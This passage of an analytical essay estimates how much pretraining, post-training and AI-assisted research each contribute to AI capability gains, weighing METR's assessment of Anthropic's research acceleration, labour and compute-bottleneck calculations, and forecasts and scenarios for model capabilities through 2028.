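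Finally, post-training may not have caught up with the new base models. A lab needs time to find suitable tasks and settings for a stronger model, and if gw's backlog account is right, OpenAI had only a few months to work on each base model before the next one was ready. If post-training is still behind, OpenAI's scores should keep rising quickly for a while even if its loss stops falling, and a freeze would take longer to have its full effect.

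These explanations are compatible, and more than one is probably true. METR's is the most useful because it also explains 2024 and the models with equal loss. It cannot easily explain Astra's results in mathematics, which look more like an ability that the indices don't measure. Under either explanation, the lack of a break is only weak evidence that better base models don't matter.

### What a freeze would remove

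Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, with an interval of 35% to 75% of the current pace. "At most" is right only if the gains from pretraining and post-training are independent or overlap. The open models improved by 13.3 points a year, of which 6.9 came at fixed loss and 6.4 accompanied better base models. Suppose a quarter of the 6.9 points depended on RL starting from steadily better base models. Freezing the loss would then leave 5.2 points a year, or 39% of the old pace. If RL could instead provide a third of the gains expected from better base models, about 9 points would remain, or 68%. Both results fall within Ivanov's interval, so the open-model data cannot settle whether synergy or overlap is stronger.

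The share also depends on where labs put their effort. Epoch AI's frontier trend, which Ivanov cites, is 16.6 points a year, so Ivanov's 52% would give about 8.6 points a year if it also held at the closed frontier. OpenAI's models improved much faster than that from 2024 to 2025 while their loss stayed nearly constant, when OpenAI could expand RL from a very low starting point. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the yearly rate after a freeze matters less than whether the remaining gains include the abilities needed to automate AI research.

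## AI systems speeding up AI research

AI assistance with research could affect every stage of training at once. The same agents can help find a better pretraining mix, a cheaper way to grade legal answers or a scaffold that wastes fewer tokens, so a change in the speed of research changes how fast all the other routes to capability gains improve. AI-assisted research could also continue during a freeze on pretraining, because an existing model can look for better post-training methods, and those methods can make it a better researcher.

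### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team.

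The main public evidence is the AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of LessWrong posts, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in speed, but that the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.) When dprkay refitted the data with both a jump and a change in slope, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one.

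When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons that METR gives. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role, and that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks independently.

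Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at a factor of two, meaning progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*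 (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' effective labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

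Progress in effective compute comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year. For total progress to double to four units while training compute still supplies one, methods must supply three, so they must improve three times as fast. If compute supplied only a third of the old progress, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

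Finding better methods takes labour and also compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and combine in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function:

research speed = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute continues on its previous trend, doubling research speed takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

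The required labour then rises, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute roughly offset this. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while staff numbers grow no faster than before, so AI has to make up the difference. Suppose methods used to double efficiency every eight months and now improve 2.5 times as fast, which at first takes 6.25 times as much labour. If each doubling takes 20% more research effort than the last, then after six months the required labour is about 9.4 times what the old pace would have needed by then. These numbers are invented, but Cotra reaches a similar result of about 10.

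The answer is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table assumes that training compute supplied half of the old progress and that AI caused the entire speed-up, and it leaves out the growing difficulty of ideas:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

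The choice of equal weights matters about as much. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and experiment compute 0.3, a threefold speed-up in methods would need 4.8 times as much labour, and with the weights reversed it would need 39 times as much.

Cotra uses "tenfold labour" to mean that each researcher gets ten days of work done each day. This is worth more than ten times as many employees, who would have to coordinate and wait for one another. Some Anthropic staff estimated a 12-fold gain in informal polls, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculation. But METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the small sample and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

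Code output supports a gain smaller than tenfold. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. For example, in a Cobb–Douglas function where coding has a weight of one third, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes even a fourfold gain in labour as very unlikely. A gain of several times now seems plausible, but the evidence for a tenfold gain comes almost entirely from assuming that AI caused a doubling.

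### Whether large-scale RL arrived late at Anthropic

nostalgebraist questions that assumption, suspecting that Anthropic's acceleration is the RL speed-up that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving about a year late. In 2024, coding agents were still too weak to be the reason. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains entirely to post-training and more RL on GPT-4o's base. If agents had later added a second doubling on top of the one from RL, the frontier should be moving at four times its original pace, and it isn't.

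This would also help explain why METR's factor is lower when it covers all developers. Progress in OpenAI's models had already sped up before October 2025, so including them makes the earlier trend steeper and the later change smaller.

Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 AECI points a year was already close to Epoch AI's figure of 14 ECI points a year for the frontier after reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's earlier trend therefore seems to include much of the first boost from RL, and a further doubling of the pace would need a second large expansion of RL or another cause. However, the two indices are not directly comparable, and nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's earlier pace on the public index was only a little above OpenAI's.

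METR also saw Anthropic's data on RL and on compute for each kind of training, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. That counts against nostalgebraist's explanation. METR's public statement about training compute doesn't rule that explanation out, because total compute could have grown at its usual rate while RL took a larger share. dprkay notes that, of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report, two mentioned hiring as a major factor and one preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

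The timing suggests that something other than AI started the acceleration. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI was making research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026. Even if this speedup applied to all research labour, methods would improve only 18% faster under Cotra's formula, because √1.4 is 1.18. If training compute accounted for half of overall progress, that progress would be only about 9% faster, so AI could hardly have doubled Anthropic's pace in late 2025.

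METR's account therefore holds only if AI's contribution grew about as quickly as the other causes faded, because the trend stayed so straight. dprkay proposes another version, in which progress was about 1.5 times the old speed for much of 2026 and reached twice the old speed only recently. Anthropic's unreleased models offer some support, since they gained 10.5 AECI points between August and November, or about 40 a year. But there are only three of these models, and their base models were also improving quickly.

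OpenAI's records weaken the case that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) argues that if it had, OpenAI should show a similar effect, because its models are not far behind. OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of AI coding tools roughly tenfold since July, and each contributor changes about eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. OpenAI's general ability scores show no acceleration in 2026. Its loss has been falling faster, but gw attributes this to a backlog of mostly human research.

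Most likely, RL and other ordinary improvements started Anthropic's acceleration, and AI now accounts for a growing share of it. It is still unclear whether that share is 30% or 80%.

### Data that would settle the cause

Anthropic could test the RL explanation directly by training one base model with its late-2025 methods and its current amount of RL compute. If the result nearly matched the current model, extra RL compute would explain most of the gain. If it fell far short, better methods would be responsible, and the company might be able to tell from its records whether people or agents had found them.

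A lab could measure how much AI helps its research by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with current models or year-old ones, then comparing the compute-equivalent gains the teams find. This would slow some projects, so a lab under competitive pressure may not want to do it. A monthly record of RL compute would be easier to publish and would at least show whether RL grew sharply just before October 2025.

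The timing of speed-ups at other labs will also help show whether large-scale RL or coding agents are the cause. If it is RL, each lab should speed up soon after it expands RL. If it is coding agents, labs with similarly good agents should speed up at about the same time, whenever they began large-scale RL. RL can no longer grow much faster than total training compute, so a speed-up that came mainly from RL should fade, while help from AI should grow as models improve. A commenter on Lifland's (2026) *Seth Lifland's Shortform* calls Anthropic's latest internal model on-trend, so progress had not slowed by November.

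### A loop with three stages

A lasting speed-up is different from one that keeps growing. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks whether AI that improves AI could accelerate progress indefinitely with a fixed supply of compute, and divides the process into three stages:

more ability → more research labour → more research effort → more ability

Suppose a gain of five ECI points doubles the labour that AI provides. With Cotra's equal weights and fixed experiment compute, total research effort rises by a factor of √2, or 1.41. If the next five points take 1.3 times as much effort as the last, they arrive in 8% less time, and progress accelerates. If they take 1.6 times as much effort, they need 13% more time, and progress slows. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real values well.

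Davidson thinks METR's findings are mainly evidence about the step from ability to labour, because a moderate rise in ECI apparently led to a large increase in useful research work. The step from labour to effort also looks somewhat stronger, since extra labour seems to have sped up progress before compute became a serious constraint. The step from effort to ability looks only a little stronger.

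nostalgebraist's explanation would change this assessment. If RL caused most of the acceleration, Anthropic's experience shows less about how much labour AI provides. It would instead show that a given amount of research effort produced more ability than expected, because RL happened to be a rich source of improvements. That is weaker evidence for a continuing loop, since the next source may not be as rich.

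Benchmark scores may also exaggerate the labour that models provide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. A short time horizon also does not rule out a large gain in labour, because a researcher can save a lot of time by handing agents many short tasks. It does suggest that people still have to plan the work and check the results.

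### Limits from compute and scale

In Cotra's formula, labour can replace experiment compute without limit, so a hundred times as much labour makes research ten times as fast even if the lab gets no additional chips. In practice, some experiments take a fixed time. Suppose 40% of a research project is spent waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten. Even if the rest speeds up in proportion to labour, ten times as much labour makes the project 2.2 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it only 2.5 times as fast.

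A doubling of progress is therefore compatible with a limit not far above the current speed. Davidson says the evidence rules out strong versions of the compute bottleneck, in which extra labour would have achieved almost nothing, but not a bottleneck that appears later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI has also levelled off, which could be an early sign of a bottleneck.

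Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. dprkay reads OpenAI's data as showing that heavy users among its researchers were each using $7,500 of tokens a day in August, double the amount about five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings. Better methods could delay this limit by reducing the tokens agents need.

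A lab cannot learn how a method behaves at a scale it lacks the compute to test, however much research labour it adds. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the size of the training run, and Davidson warns that much of future progress may depend on methods that share this property. If so, a lab with many automated researchers but no growth in training compute could improve what works at its current scale and still miss some of the largest gains.

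A frozen base model would impose a milder version of this limit. Researchers could not use methods that need a larger network, but they could still increase RL compute and use the chips freed from pretraining to run more post-training experiments. AI labour would keep growing only as far as post-training made the models better at research. If it stopped growing while new ideas kept getting harder to find, the speed-up would shrink. In the earlier example with 9.4 times as much labour, the pace of research on methods would fall from 2.5 times its old level to twice that level in about eight months. Sustaining a doubled pace for years would therefore require post-training to keep making the models much better at research.

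## Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

A forecaster can predict how capable models will be in 2028 by extending the trend in their test scores, or by estimating the gains from pretraining and post-training separately and combining them. Extending the trend requires no theory of why models improve, but it assumes that the causes of past progress will continue, so it can't show what would happen if base models stopped improving. Separate estimates can, because the forecaster can set the gains from pretraining to zero. But they depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how much research a better model can automate.

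### Choosing a curve

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. The main test was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch also dropped results from the data to see whether a different curve would perform best.

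On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and Epoch suggests that labs had not aimed their RL at such restricted tasks. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the faster trend may not hold for work that is harder to check.

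The winning curve is less useful for prediction than its test results suggest. Nobody could have drawn its second line in June 2024, because there were no reasoning models yet, and the curve cannot be used to predict the next such break. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures. If progress is now 14 points a year, a constant pace would add 7.0 points in six months and a pace that grows by 20% a year would add 7.3, a difference too small to detect with any current index. Over four years, the gains would be 56 and 82 points.

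Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning line rises 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 in June, half a point above the line. The line reaches 169.9 at the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 166.2 to 176.3 for a new record-setting model. At the same slope, it would reach 198 at the end of 2028 and 227 at the end of 2030, but Epoch has tested predictions only up to twelve months ahead.

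No model released by mid-August had beaten Fable 5, and by then the line was two points above its score. This pause is too short to show a slowdown, because the record also rose by only 0.3 points between August and October 2025 before rising by almost three in November.

### Time horizons when tasks last for weeks

METR's time horizon grows exponentially, so extrapolating it gives more dramatic forecasts. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated a long-run doubling time of 196 days. Recent models have improved faster. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If the horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 196 days, it reaches about 510 hours, or three months of full-time work, at the end of 2028. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 5,000 hours, or two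 and a half years of full-time work.

The starting point is just as uncertain. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12. METR's January test suite had 228 tasks. Only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31. To measure a three-week task properly, METR would have to pay several experts for three weeks each, and some of them would fail.

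The lengths of the much longer tasks in the November update from Kinniment and colleagues are only estimates. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the update's open-ended tasks, which have no simple pass or fail. The longest tasks are hard to measure because nobody knows exactly how long they take and often no program can grade the results.

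These problems affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the growth rate would be wrong too, but the analysis could not test for this.

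Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from data how difficulty for AI changes with task length. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so their doublings below that length are a poor guide to the next ones.

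Forecasts of real work need another correction. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for the same models. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The growth rate also needs correcting, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.

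### The AI Futures Model

The best-known model of the inputs comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), its first major forecast, describes a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

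In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the calculations behind that scenario. The model has 33 parameters and three stages. First, growth in effective compute leads to an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Faster coding then helps AI acquire "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments. In the last stage, AI systems improve their successors with little human help. The new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed less help from AI before then.

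To work out how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, the model originally used time horizons. Forecasters had to choose the horizon such a system would have and decide whether each doubling would come faster than the last. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. A simplified calculation shows how much the second choice matters. Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of one hour in April 2026, and the next doubling takes four months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 11 doublings away:

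| Each doubling takes | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27 months | mid-2028 |
| the same time | 44 months | end of 2029 |
| 10% more time | 74 months | mid-2032 |

The full model is even more sensitive to this parameter. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing it alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

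The August revision added two other ways to set the requirement, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer the one based on coding speed-up. They assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.2, the top of the range in an earlier METR study, this growth would take 33 months and give May 2029.

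All three methods gave similar dates, but the three forecasters weighted the evidence differently. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming that labs went as fast as they could, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

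### The November revision

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led the group to forecast much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

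They calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of one that large by November. Among the model's simulated futures that match this acceleration, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Simpler methods give later dates. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

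The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several depend on the same Anthropic data or on METR's disputed reading of it. If AI caused only a 1.2-fold speed-up, the August forecast would need much less revision. But one of the simple methods, which extends the recent rate of progress without further acceleration, still points to 2027.

The model is also of limited use for judging a freeze on base models. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines gains from every stage of training, so it has no separate setting for post-training.

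### Slower forecasts

METR's model, published in February, is simpler than the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. It forecasts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. On this forecast, very capable AI could arrive within several years even if the AI Futures Model's fast route to superintelligence fails. But METR published the model nine months before its assessment of Anthropic, so the forecast doesn't use the assessment's evidence.

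In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would push those dates back unless AI made up the difference.

By the earlier figures, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods add 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows about 12.6-fold. If compute growth fell to twofold, effective compute would grow 5.6-fold a year, which is 68% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. To restore the old pace, AI-assisted research would have to help methods improve 6.3-fold a year, 1.8 times their previous rate on the same scale. A slowdown in compute growth could therefore cancel most of the gain from AI-assisted research.

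Pachocki wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI could conceivably bring a surge of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. But testing a pretraining method that helps only at large scale requires a large training run, whereas a computer can check a proof in minutes. Pretraining advances may therefore arrive in bursts, when a new base model combines many of them, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's backlog in 2026.

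### Surveys of researchers

AI researchers as a group have given much later dates than these specialists. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

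The answers depended heavily on the wording. For the question of when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey also predates reasoning models and the mathematical results of 2026, so it is better evidence of how quickly expert opinion can change than of what researchers expect now.

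The AI Futures group follows the evidence closely and revises its forecasts every few months, but it has only a few members, and they share many assumptions. When new reports lead them to change their forecasts, the change is not independent confirmation of those reports.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Trends from before 2025 badly underestimated later progress. Extending Epoch's line for models without long reasoning gives a best ECI score of about 144 in June 2026, 19 points below Fable 5's score. About 12 points of that gap had appeared by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely changed by then, so the gap came mainly from RL and longer reasoning.

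Some people had expected RL to produce an even larger jump. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that a large expansion of RL could bring time horizons of eight hours by that month. Time horizons doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically, but they did not jump suddenly.

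Others, including Epoch AI and Ord, expected in 2025 the gains from RL to shrink soon. Overall scores kept rising at about the same pace or faster in 2026, so these forecasts may have been wrong about capability even if they were right about RL compute.

Time-horizon forecasts for 2026 also proved cautious. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40. Opus 4.6 appeared three weeks later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, when the long-run trend from Opus 4.5 would have given only about 6. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate is wide enough to include 6 hours.

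*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated progress on most measures. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, and the August update gives 70–90%. These averages include a much larger error on how much AI would speed up AI research. In February, the speed-up was only about 17% of what they had predicted, but by November they estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up may really have grown that fast, or METR's estimate may overstate AI's contribution.

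Forecasters also misjudged which tasks models would improve at. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons on easily checked software tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, whereas its author had expected them to be about four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons were a third to a half as long as on METR's suite. A forecaster could therefore be both too cautious about coding benchmarks and too optimistic about ordinary work.

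Forecasters misjudged reinforcement learning (RL) more than any other route to capability gains. Before it arrived, they did not foresee how much it would add. Later, they disagreed about how long its gains would continue, and they expected those gains to be more even across tasks than they were.

### Three scenarios to the end of 2028

The scenarios below illustrate how the earlier estimates combine. They start from Claude Fable 5.2's AECI of 179.4 in late 2026 and cover two years. They assume that AI speeds up research no more than it does now, and that nobody pauses development.

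In the first scenario, labs freeze their base models and continue post-training. The earlier comparisons of models with nearly equal loss suggested 10 to 15 points in the first year. Labs can no longer expand RL cheaply, so suppose the second year brings 50–80% as much, or 5 to 12 points:

10 + 5 = 15 points at the low end, and 15 + 12 = 27 at the high end

In the second scenario, labs build better base models but give each one the same post-training as in late 2026. The low rate is 6 points a year, which is what the ECI gained before reasoning models and close to the 6.4 points that accompanied better bases among open models. The high rate for 2027 is 18, from the smallest contribution that better bases seem to have made to Anthropic's unreleased models, 4.5 points in three months. For 2028 it falls to 8, about half of recent frontier progress, because a burst of pretraining improvements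 is unlikely to last:

6 + 6 = 12 points at the low end, and 18 + 8 = 26 at the high end

In the third scenario, labs do both. Adding the two gains together gives 27 to 53 points. If RL can replace a third of the gains from better base models, the overlap removes about 4 points over two years, based on the open-model figures. If a quarter of post-training's gains depend on better base models, the synergy adds about 3 points. Allowing for either effect widens the range to 23 to 56 points.

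| Scenario | Gain by end of 2028 | AECI at end of 2028 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base, continuing post-training | 15–27 | 194–206 | 200 |
| Better bases, fixed post-training | 12–26 | 191–205 | 198 |
| Both | 23–56 | 202–235 | 219 |

The third range is consistent with Anthropic's record. Two years at Anthropic's pace before October 2025, about 15 points a year, would bring it to 209. Two years at its recent pace of 29 points a year would bring it to 237, slightly above the range.

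Epoch's public scores suggest that the lower half of the third range is more likely. On Epoch's index, GPT-4o scored 128.8, GPT-4.5 scored 8.8 points above it, and o3 scored 18.3 points above it. If the two gains added fully, a model with both would score 155.9. GPT-5.5, which had reasoning training and about the same loss as GPT-4.5, scored 158.7. That is only 2.8 points more, although OpenAI had another year after o3 to improve its post-training, which suggests that the two kinds of gain partly overlap.

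The midpoint forecast for both routes is 19 points higher than the one for a frozen base. If five points still corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, as Epoch found on its public index, the horizon would be about 14 times as long with both routes. The AECI may not follow that relationship, and nobody has tested the relationship on tasks that take people months.

Faster research could matter as much as better base models. If AI doubled the pace of post-training gains in 2028, the frozen-base scenario would add 10 to 24 points that year instead of 5 to 12 and end between 199 and 218. The top of that range is close to the midpoint for labs that improve both pretraining and post-training without the speedup.
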